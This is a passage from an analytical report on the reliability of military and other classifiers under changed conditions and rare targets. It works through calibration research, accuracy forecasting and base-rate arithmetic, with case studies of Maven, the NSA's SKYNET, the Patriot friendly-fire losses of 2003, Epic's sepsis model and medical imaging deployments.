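### Satellite images from later years

Pixelation and blur are artificial, and real changes may be gentler. *WILDS* (2020) introduced a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, such as when photographs come from new wildlife cameras or tissue slides come from new hospitals. Its satellite task, FMoW-WILDS, is the closest to military use. A network must classify each image as one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge.

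The task splits its images by date. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), networks train on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on 11,327 other images from those years and 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Researchers report average accuracy on the later images and accuracy in the worst of five world regions, which would reveal poor results in Africa, for example, even if results in Europe were good. A military could split its archive by year and theatre in the same way, without collecting new images.

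Scores on the satellite task may come from different versions of it, as with MSTAR's extended tests. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes a version that has more than 340,000 training images from 45 countries and holds out 17 other countries.

Newer networks for satellite images still lose accuracy when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested geospatial foundation models, which are large networks trained on many satellite images and adaptable to different tasks. Models that performed almost equally well on clean images lost accuracy and calibration under simulated changes to the images, and their ranking changed substantially in most of the conditions tested.

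### Confidence under shift

A fall in accuracy would do less harm if the classifier's confidence fell with it, because operators could then ignore the doubtful detections. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this happens. It compared several methods of producing confidence scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images damaged in 16 ways, at five strengths each.

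They measured calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a group has an average confidence of 90% and is right 70% of the time, the gap is 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all groups, weighted by group size.

A common correction, called temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a number that developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-back images. It worked well on clean and slightly damaged images, but calibration error increased significantly as the damage got worse. In a separate test on advertising data, it made the confidence scores worse when the data shifted. So the Air Force classifier that was confident and mostly wrong failed in a way that researchers had already seen in ordinary networks.

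Ensembles, which average the answers of several separately trained networks, helped most. Five networks gave most of the gain. Ensembles still lost accuracy and calibration as the damage increased, but more slowly than the other methods.

A military can also add software that flags unfamiliar images, but higher test accuracy doesn't reliably mean better flags. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks and found that the ability to detect unfamiliar images first rose with test accuracy, then fell among the most accurate networks. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports that the share of radar images a network treated as familiar was mostly unrelated to its accuracy.

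### The case that the loss is predictable

Recht and colleagues' experiment also contains the best-known evidence that shifted accuracy follows a pattern. When they plotted each network's new ImageNet score against its old one, the points lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The line predicts 68.6% accuracy on the new images for a network that scores 80% on the old ones. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) calls this pattern accuracy-on-the-line and notes that it also appears with many other shifts in computer vision. Once the line is fitted, researchers can forecast another network's accuracy on the new images from its score on the old ones alone.

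Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. The chance that a network classifies an image correctly depends on the difference between the network's skill and the image's difficulty. If the new images are harder but require the same skill, every network loses accuracy in a regular way and the ranking stays the same. They warn that this may not be the true explanation. The model would not apply to a change that requires a different skill, such as recognising a vehicle by its heat when the network has learned to use its colour.

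The line is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that ordinary scores did not predict performance on damaged images. Recht's networks had old scores ranging from 21% to 83%, and a gap that large usually remains when the images change. D'Amour's ResNet-50 copies all scored about 76% and the BiT copies about 86%, so within each group there was almost no difference in skill for the ordinary test to detect. Armies are more likely to face the second situation, because competing suppliers' classifiers will probably have similar scores.

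Fitting the line also requires labelled images from the new conditions, so the line can't provide the first forecast for a new theatre. But after labelling one set of winter images and testing ten classifiers on it, a military could estimate an eleventh classifier's winter accuracy without testing it on winter images.

Other methods predict accuracy from unlabelled field images, which a drone can collect in large numbers on its first flight. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called Average Thresholded Confidence. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 labelled test images right, the developer finds the confidence level that the classifier exceeds on exactly 900 of them, say 0.7. If it exceeds 0.7 on 640 of 1,000 field images, the forecast is 64% accuracy. In the paper's experiments, these forecasts were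 two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Developers have a sounder basis for predicting accuracy when only the proportions of the classes change and each class looks the same as before. They can then estimate the new proportions from unlabelled images and reweight the test results. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses the same assumption to estimate calibration. In its experiments on tumour images, the estimates were reliable over a wide range of class mixes and improved with more data.

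Large pretrained models are another reason for optimism because they can lose less accuracy in new conditions. BiT, one such model, lost about 31 points of accuracy on pixelated photographs, compared with 56 for ResNet-50. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Wiles and colleagues, who found that larger models and larger training datasets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration when conditions differ from those in training. If such models reduce the loss enough, errors in predicting it will matter less.

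Evidence from military images is limited and recent. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, used 289 images of military vehicles, cropped from three public videos from Ukraine, to test a large model that had learned to match pictures with text. The model received no further training on such vehicles and only had to name broad types, such as truck or self-propelled artillery.

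The model was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. Alblas and colleagues attribute the variation to video quality. For a model without special training, 81% and 88% are impressive scores, though the videos may have been in its original training data. Someone who had tested it only on the first and third videos would have expected about 85% on the second. Images from one video share its camera, weather and terrain, so the 289 images are closer to three independent trials than to 289.

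### Why such forecasts can fail

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images under every kind of shift. Accuracy depends partly on how often an object with a given appearance is a tank, and unlabelled images show only how often that appearance occurs in the field.

A small invented example shows how much this can matter. A classifier flags any vehicle with a long, thin shape on top as a tank. The test set has 500 tanks, of which it flags 450, and 500 trucks, of which it flags 150 because they carry pipes or cranes. It is right about 800 vehicles, or 80%. In the field, it then flags 360 of 1,000 vehicles. There are at least two explanations:

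| | Tanks are rarer, but tanks and trucks look as before | Long shapes are rarer, but mean the same as before |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged vehicles that are tanks | 90 of 360 | 270 of 360 |
| Unflagged vehicles that are trucks | 630 of 640 | 560 of 640 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 83% |

The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so collecting a million more would confirm that the classifier flags 36% of vehicles but wouldn't show which case is true. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guarantees for individual classes: more unlabelled data doesn't help unless some assumption links the field to the test set. That assumption could come from an intelligence officer who knew that the enemy had withdrawn most of its tanks, or from a small sample of vehicles whose identity someone had checked.

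It has been proved that no method can always predict accuracy in new conditions, but how often methods work in practice has to be tested. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison so far in *ODP-Bench*, testing ten methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. They scored each method on how well it ranked the models by accuracy, from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the exact reverse, and counted methods scoring above 0.7 as effective.

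At least half of the ten prediction methods were effective on only 8 of the 29 datasets. They did best on artificially damaged data, which most earlier studies had used. Garg's method was among the best, scoring above 0.7 on 19 datasets, including 0.96 on the satellite task. But no method was effective on iWildCam or TerraInc, whose images come from cameras in new locations, much as a drone unit's would after a move.

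Methods for predicting accuracy had both their best and some of their worst results when the background changed. Nine methods worked on NICO++, in which many kinds of object appear on grass, on rock or in water. Only one worked on Waterbirds, in which waterbirds appear mostly over water in training but on land in the test, and two came close to ranking the models in reverse. Yu and colleagues think that models become overconfident when a background appears with only one class throughout training. If so, shortcuts such as the grass in MSTAR both lower accuracy in the field and make forecasts of it less reliable.

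These rankings also make the methods look more useful for military purposes than they are. A method can rank ten classifiers correctly and still overestimate the accuracy of each by 20 percentage points. A military could use such a method to choose the best classifier, but not to decide whether that classifier is good enough to use.

Researchers are trying to predict accuracy with less reliance on a model's own confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence, which may catch errors that the two models don't share. On the second Ukrainian video, however, the general-purpose model was wrong more than half the time.

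### What would settle the question

A fair test of forecasting would require the forecasters to commit to their predictions before anyone had labelled the field images. They would freeze the classifier, state its expected accuracy at a new site with a margin of error, and list the conditions they expected to affect it. Independent analysts would then establish the true identities of a random sample of objects at the site. For a forecast of about 70%, a sample of 400 independent objects would be enough to measure the true accuracy to within about 5 points.

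The number of sites matters more than the number of images. Showing with 95% confidence that forecasts fall within their margin at 95% of sites would require testing at least 59 sites without a miss, or more sites if any forecast missed. No published trial of target classifiers comes close to this. A military could start with its archive, hiding the labels for each theatre and year in turn. *Suitability Filter* (2025) splits the public satellite task by year and region in this way to test a method of checking classifiers in use.

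The forecasts would also have to beat simple guesses, such as the accuracy at the last site or the average fall in accuracy at all earlier ones. If they did no better than these, the extra calculations would be worthless, even if the actual accuracy fell within the forecasts' margins of error. The sites would need to include some with new sensors, new vehicles and opponents trying to hide, because success at 59 similar desert sites would be weak evidence that the forecasts would work in a jungle.

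If the forecasts proved accurate in such a trial, that would support relying on a clean test score plus a forecast for the kinds of change the trial covered. If they failed mainly because the mix of conditions was unknown, better intelligence and weather data could improve them. If they often failed from causes no one had listed, the problem would be harder to fix, and a commander would need labelled results from each new theatre before trusting the classifier there.

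## Rare targets and the share of alarms that are false

A classifier's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how common targets are as well as on its recall and false-positive rate. Users therefore cannot calculate precision from those two rates alone, even if both are forecast exactly. A developer can put equal numbers of launchers and trucks into a test set, but a drone over a city may encounter thousands of ordinary vehicles for each launcher.

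### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Among N objects there are N × b targets, and the classifier flags N × b × r of them. It also flags N × (1 − b) × f of the non-targets. Precision is the number of right alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability after new evidence, which here is an alarm. Dividing right alarms by wrong ones gives a simpler version:

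right alarms / wrong alarms = (targets / non-targets) × (r / f)

The ratio of recall to false-positive rate, r / f, measures how strongly an alarm indicates a target. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a ratio of 95. In a test with 100 targets and 100 other objects, it would raise 95 correct alarms and one false one, a precision of 99%.

The same classifier then searches 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It flags 95 of the launchers and 999 (1%) of the other 99,900 vehicles. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are correct, a precision of 8.7%, even though its error rates are the same and it still classifies about 99% of all the vehicles correctly.

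If unfamiliar conditions also lower the classifier's recall to 60% and raise its false-positive rate to 5%, it flags 60 of the 100 launchers and 4,995 of the 99,900 other vehicles, so its precision is 1.2%.

| Base rate | Precision at 95% recall, 1% false positives | Precision at 60% recall, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 92% |
| 10% | 91% | 57% |
| 1% | 49% | 11% |
| 0.1% (the launchers) | 8.7% | 1.2% |
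| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

On a balanced test, the change in conditions lowers precision by only 7 points, but among the 100,000 vehicles it leaves more than 80 false alarms for each correct one. Most of the loss of precision among those vehicles comes from the higher false-positive rate, which alone would reduce precision from 8.7% to 1.9%. The lower recall alone would reduce it to 5.7%. The usual radar tests contain no non-targets, so they can't measure the false-positive rate, which matters most when targets are rare.

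A classifier with a precision of 8.7% can still be useful. An analyst who spent a minute on each vehicle would need almost 1,700 hours to check all 100,000, but only about 18 hours to check the alarms, which include 95 of the 100 launchers. Advocates of early fielding can fairly call that a success, provided that nobody fires on an alarm before someone has checked it.

For 90% of the alarms to be right, the classifier could raise only about 10 or 11 false alarms among the 99,900 other vehicles. Its false-positive rate would have to be near 0.01%, about a hundredth of what the test measured. The balanced test could not establish such a rate, because one false alarm among 100 non-targets is consistent with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Among the 100,000 vehicles, precision would be 79% at the lower rate and 1.7% at the higher one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough,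 a tester would need to run the classifier on about 28,000 non-targets without a single false alarm. Those non-targets would also have to resemble the ones on the mission, since pictures of family cars would be weak evidence of how often the classifier mistakes fuel tankers for targets.

### Ten wrong detections per square kilometre

Over open country nobody can count the non-targets, so engineers report false-alarm density, the number of false alarms per unit area. *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), a book review also headlined *Point, click, destroy*, gives the only public figure for Maven. It reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, the system was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed.

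Precision then depends on how many targets a square kilometre contains. The table uses invented densities and assumes that the software finds 60% of the targets.

| Targets per square kilometre | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (a packed column) | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 6% |
| 0.05 (one in 20 square kilometres) | 0.03 | 10 | 0.3% |

Analysts could use the same software easily along a road full of tanks, but almost all its detections in the surrounding countryside would be false. Searching 500 square kilometres would produce about 5,000 false detections. New images of the same area might produce thousands more the next day, although some would be the same sheds and rocks, which analysts could mark once and then ignore.

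The Maven figure can't be converted into a false-positive rate without the number of objects the software considered. Ten wrong detections among 1,000 cars, sheds and haystacks would be a rate of 1%, while ten among 100 would be 10%. The review also doesn't give the sensor, the confidence threshold or the meaning of "incorrect", which might include a truck labelled as a tank as well as a box drawn around a bush. A unit that lowered the threshold to avoid missing launchers would have knowingly accepted a high density of wrong detections.

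### SKYNET and 55 million phones

The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare, including police face recognition in a crowd. The best-documented intelligence example is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for terrorism suspects. It didn't use images, but the NSA recorded its test in unusual detail. The Intercept (2015), a news site, reported on the program from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked and published a set of NSA slides from June 2012, *SKYNET* (2015).

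The NSA was looking for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and it knew which phones seven of them used. Its analysts described each phone by up to 80 features of its travel and use. They trained the software on six of the couriers' phones, checked whether it could pick out the seventh, and repeated this until each phone had been left out once. For comparison, they drew 100,000 Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. That assumption is probably harmless, because couriers are so rare that a random sample would contain very few.

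A simple detector compared each phone with the average courier. With the threshold set to catch half of the couriers, it flagged 20% of the random phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, flagged 0.18%. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008%, with half of the couriers still missed.

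The NSA ran the software on about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that the software would mislabel about 99,000 people at a false-alarm rate of 0.18% and 4,400 at 0.008%. Applying those rates to Pakistan's whole population, which Nextgov gives as about 182 million, would give roughly 328,000 and 14,600 people. The phone-based estimates are better because the NSA didn't score everyone, but they count phones, and one person may have several.

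Precision depends on the number of couriers, which is unknown. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the software would find 500 of them. About 10% of the flagged phones would then be couriers' phones if there were 4,400 false alarms, and 0.5% if there were 99,000. Even at the lower false-alarm rate, Pakistan would need to have 8,800 couriers' phones for half of the alarms to be right.

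These error rates are also less certain than they look. If the software found four of the seven couriers, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. A rate of 0.008% means it flagged eight of the 100,000 random phones. Using seven other couriers to set the threshold could have shifted it slightly and changed that number a great deal.

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, says in Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* that there are too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the NSA's assessment is worthless if it used the same records for both. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate.

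The NSA did keep the tested courier out of training, so Ball's conditional objection doesn't apply to its recall figure, but it may apply to the false-alarm rate. Popular Science describes the NSA training the software on all the random phones before using it to search for the hidden courier among them, and the slides don't mention setting any of those phones aside. A random forest can largely memorise the examples it trains on. If the software had memorised those 100,000 phones as innocent, it would have flagged a smaller share of them than of the other 55 million.

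The run on all 55 million phones gives a rough check. The NSA already had 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones under surveillance, about 33 times the average of 0.64 expected in a random 500. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track", but the other 479 phones belonged to people the NSA was not watching. Some of those people could have been undiscovered couriers. Some of the 21 may also not have been couriers, since the part of the list that The Intercept describes includes members of Pakistan's spy agency and one person identified only as "Sikh Extremist".

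The highest-scoring phone on the route between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden and "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda. The Intercept points out that he already had a number on a terrorism watch list, so the government had probably suspected him earlier, although accounts of the case often blame the software for the accusation. If Zaidan is telling the truth, the software wrongly scored a reporter's travel as a courier's. Analysts may have taken that error for a success because he was already under suspicion.

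No published document shows that a SKYNET alarm led to a strike. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), a post on a university website, repeats a claim from Ars Technica that many people killed by the United States may have been innocent. It links this claim to a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, that "we kill people based on metadata", but Hayden was speaking about metadata in general. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used SKYNET's results.

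Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says the program probably did not choose targets alone, and that metadata was more likely one of several sources for analysts and commanders. A second NSA presentation published by The Intercept, titled *SKYNET*, supports this. It lists the courier model among many analytic tools, including searches for people who swap handsets or have links to known suspects, and describes a human evaluating the results and setting priorities. Popular Science adds that US drone strikes had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than 99,000, so the government clearly did not treat every match as a threat.

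Zaidan later sued, alleging that his SKYNET listing made it plausible that he was on a US kill list. According to Midpage, a legal research site, the court dismissed his claims for lack of standing, meaning that he had not shown an injury on which he could sue. The ruling therefore didn't establish whether SKYNET influenced strikes.

Human sources also make mistakes, and Just Security sees no particular reason in the law of war to treat SKYNET's output differently from an informant's tip. The main issue is how much weight the people choosing targets give it. If only 10% of alarms are correct, a person identified by an alarm alone has a 90% chance of being the wrong person. Even a correctly identified person may not be a lawful target, because belonging to a suspect network is not sufficient grounds for an attack.

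### The Patriot losses of 2003

Even an air defence system with a very low error rate can kill people by mistake when friendly aircraft far outnumber hostile missiles. The Patriot system shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq partly for this reason. Operators' excessive trust in the machine, which critics of hasty fielding usually emphasize, also contributed.

A Defense Science Board (2005) task force of Pentagon advisers reviewed the Patriot system's performance. Patriot was assigned to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against missiles that home in on a radar, but it had no general air defence role. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot units, which engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas. The Board counts eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

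Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the Board describes as 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot units classified two of those aircraft as missiles, one radar-homing and the other ballistic, and fired on them. Three crew members died. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. Fox News reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft.

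Counted by engagement, Patriot's recall was 9 out of 9 and its precision was 9 out of 11, or 82%. It fired on 2 of 41,000 friendly sorties, or 0.005%. A supplier could present these as excellent test results. The false-positive rate is half the maximum that the launcher classifier could have and still reach 90% precision.

A sortie could also pass several Patriot units, each of which might misclassify it. The Board estimates that the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so "even very-low-probability failures" could lead to such losses. With two million independent observations and an error rate of one in a million, the expected number of errors is two, and the chance of at least one is 86%. Reducing that chance to about 10% would require an error rate of one in 20 million. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 60 million observations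 without an error, far more than live trials could provide.

Some failures were neither rare nor surprising, so bad luck over millions of observations doesn't fully explain the incidents. The system that aircraft use to identify themselves to friendly forces by radio "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Board also warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exactly what caused each incident.

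Patriot's operating rules were meant for a different base rate. Its designers had made it largely automatic to cope with heavy missile attacks. When many incoming objects are missiles, most alarms are right and a crew that hesitates may let a missile through. In Iraq the same rules applied even though thousands of friendly aircraft were flying for each missile. The Board recommended giving operators more control, changing the software, displays and training to match, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft.

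### Narrowing the search before the classifier runs

Militaries normally narrow the search before using a classifier, for example with radio intercepts, informants' reports or knowledge of where launchers usually hide. If intelligence picks out an area with 2,000 vehicles, of which 80 are launchers, the base rate rises from 0.1% to 4%. With 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier flags 76 launchers and about 19 other vehicles, so precision rises from 8.7% to 80%.

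The search misses the 20 launchers outside the area, so it finds 76 of the 100 instead of 95. If the classifier also does worse in the new conditions, with 60% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, it flags 48 launchers and 96 other vehicles. Precision is then 33%, which is much better than 1.2% but still means that two alarms in three are false.

The gain disappears if the intelligence is wrong. If an area thought to hold 80 launchers holds only 2, the number expected among any 2,000 of the vehicles, precision there is 8.7%, as before, but the staff would believe that four in five alarms were right.

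Narrowing the search can also raise the false-positive rate, because the remaining non-targets tend to resemble targets. A search of roads and depots suitable for launchers leaves out most family cars but keeps the heavy lorries. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the non-targets in such places, rather than 1%, it produces 192 false alarms and precision falls from 80% to 28%.

The NSA measured SKYNET's false-alarm rates on random phones, most of which travelled less than a courier's. If analysts first kept only phones that moved regularly between Peshawar and Lahore, they would remove the phones of millions of people who rarely travel and keep those of the reporters, traders and drivers who are hardest to tell from couriers. The slides contain a hint of this effect, as the simple detector did "much worse" when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones seen in Pakistan but never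 outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. A military that narrows its search should therefore measure the classifier's error rates again on the objects that remain.

### Combining sensors

A military can also check each alarm with another sensor. If a camera and a radar make their errors independently, their evidence multiplies:

right alarms / wrong alarms = (targets / non-targets) × (r₁ / f₁) × (r₂ / f₂)

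If each sensor has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the odds that a vehicle flagged by both is a launcher are (1 / 999) × 95 × 95, or about 9 to 1. Both sensors flag 90 of the 100 launchers and 10 of the 99,900 other vehicles, so precision is 90%. A single classifier would need a false-positive rate near 0.01% to match that precision. If both sensors worsen to 60% recall and 5% false positives, they agree on 36 launchers and 250 other vehicles, and precision falls to 13%.

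The calculation depends heavily on the two sensors making independent errors. A long fuel tanker may look like a launcher to both the camera and the radar. If 10% of the vehicles that fool the camera also fool the radar, instead of 1%, false alarms rise from 10 to 100 and precision falls to 47%. An enemy can also cause shared errors deliberately. Adding 50 decoys that fool both sensors would reduce precision from 90% to 60%.

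Separate sensors also help only if someone combines their readings correctly. In 2003 the coalition had radars on aircraft and ships as well as on Patriot units. The Board found that people tended to assume these systems shared their data, but the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The radio identification system should have been an independent check on the software's classification, but such a check adds little if it often fails. If the software misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 10,000 and the radio check independently fails once in 1,000 times, both fail for one aircraft in 10 million. If the radio check fails one time in five, both fail for one in 50,000.

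The links have improved since then. Manson said on a podcast with Bateman that about 179 data feeds go into the Maven Smart System. But the number of feeds doesn't show how much independent evidence they provide. If a satellite image leads an analyst to report a launcher, and the report then appears beside the image on screen, the staff may count one observation twice. To test the claim for sensor fusion, a military would have to record how often its sensors are wrong about the same objects, and nobody has published such a count for Maven.

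### A declared combat zone at sea

Almost everyone in a city is a civilian, but a military might be able to clear civilian ships from a patch of ocean. Officials discussing a possible war with China told Manson that once a military has declared a section of the sea a combat zone and commercial ships have had time to leave, it can treat whatever remains as hostile. They argued that an algorithm would then be good enough if it could detect something there, even if it couldn't tell which ship it was.

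An algorithm that flags every ship doesn't distinguish enemy ships from others, so its precision equals the base rate. If a zone contains 40 enemy ships and 10 others, 80% of its alarms are right. A classifier that can tell them apart has much higher precision, even with mediocre error rates. With 60% recall and a 5% false positive rate, it would flag 24 enemy ships and on average less than one other, for a precision of about 98%.

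But this works only if civilians leave. If 300 fishing boats stay because their crews missed the warning or can't afford to stop fishing, the mediocre classifier wrongly flags about 15 vessels along with the 24 enemy ships, so its precision is about 61%. The cruder algorithm flags all 350 vessels, of which only 40 are hostile. Somebody would therefore have to check how many civilians were still in the zone, and keep checking as boats drifted in.

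Waves and floating debris can also cause false alarms in an empty sea. One wrong detection per 100 square kilometres, a thousandth of Maven's reported density over land, would produce 100 false alarms in a zone 100 kilometres on each side. A drone boat that attacked a wave would kill no one, but such attacks could waste many of a fleet's limited weapons.

Manson adds that a force using such software would have to be especially careful about its own ships. The Patriot losses support her warning, since the victims were coalition aircrew and friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. A zone without civilians raises the base rate of enemy targets only if friendly forces also stay out of it or the software can reliably recognise them.

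## What happened when medical and police classifiers were deployed

Hospitals and police forces also use classifiers to find rare cases among many harmless ones, and they can often check afterwards whether an alarm was right. Doctors learn whether a patient developed the disease, and an officer can ask a flagged passer-by for identification. Their records therefore show how far performance in the field differs from test scores.

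### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

Researchers usually rate such a model by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing therefore gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside researchers who tested Epic's first version got values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

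*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites four of these outside tests, including one that Wong led in 2021, and suggests why their results differed from Epic's. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one.

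Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, deals with some of the earlier faults, and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. In a video meeting, Epic told Wong's team that its internal tests at three sites gave this version an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. The team then followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each tuned the model. About 3.3% of the visits involved sepsis. To compare the sites, the team set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

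| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases among visits scored | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The results supported Epic's figures, with one site just below Epic's range and two above it. The hospitals also kept calculating the first version's scores without showing them to staff. On the same patients, that version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. The second version did better at every site, but Epic had changed the algorithm and the inputs as well as adding local tuning. Nobody ran the second version without tuning, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from tuning.

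Even a tuned model with a good AUROC gave between three and seven false alarms for each correct one. MetroHealth's model ranked patients better than Oregon's but had lower precision, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differed widely. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and its staff would have had no obvious sign of the missed cases.

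The 60% recall is generous because it excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. The team left them out on Epic's advice, since the model's early scores are unreliable without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers recall there from 60% to about 42%.

The labels also miss sepsis cases that nobody suspected, because the team counted a case only if staff had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alarm may also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which makes the alarm more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this could have inflated the results, although sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new model was introduced.

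### X-rays from another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied whether networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays work at hospitals that didn't supply their training images. Using 158,323 X-rays from three institutions, they found that performance varied between sites. The largest of the three collections has 112,120 images from only 30,805 patients, so splitting it into training and test sets at random by image would inflate the score, much as splitting drone video by frame does.

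*Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* compares four networks that sort children's X-rays into normal, bacterial and viral cases. On a public collection from Guangzhou, China, the best network had an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. When the researchers repeated the experiment with images from a hospital in Hainan, average F1 fell by up to 0.19, depending on the network. For the network with the largest drop, the F1 score for viral pneumonia fell by 0.32.

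Doctors in Hainan also used a stricter procedure to decide which kind of pneumonia each child had, so part of the drop may come from the labels rather than the X-rays. A target classifier's score would similarly change if analysts adopted a narrower definition of a launcher.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has too many diabetic patients for its eye specialists to examine promptly. Google developed software that grades the damage from a photograph of the retina. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme. The test used only "gradable" photographs, which excluded any too dark or blurred to judge.

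Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics and found that local conditions affected both the software's performance and the nurses' work. The software rejected poor-quality photographs, leaving nurses to deal with patients who had no result.

Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 patients, and the software rejects 200 of the images and grades 95% of the other 800 correctly. A developer could report 95% accuracy, but the clinic would get 760 right answers, 40 wrong ones, and 200 patients to send elsewhere. Rejecting those 200 images is much safer than guessing, but only if somebody has time to see the patients. Accuracy figures for such a system should be reported with its rejection rate.

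The software nevertheless performed well in the field. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a study of 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software produced a result during the visit, and a regional specialist checked every image as a safeguard. Its accuracy in detecting sight-threatening damage was 94.7%, judged against a separate panel of retina specialists.

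The classifier did well in ordinary use, and the study had better ground truth than most military tests have. The study began before either of the earlier papers appeared, so it isn't evidence that Google had repaired the faults that nurses described. In the study, 31.5% of patients received a referral, but this figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor vision and ungradable photographs, so it doesn't show how often image quality was the problem.

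### Measuring face recognition with volunteers

Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a street camera with a watchlist of photographs, usually of people the police want to find. When the system finds a possible match, it alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

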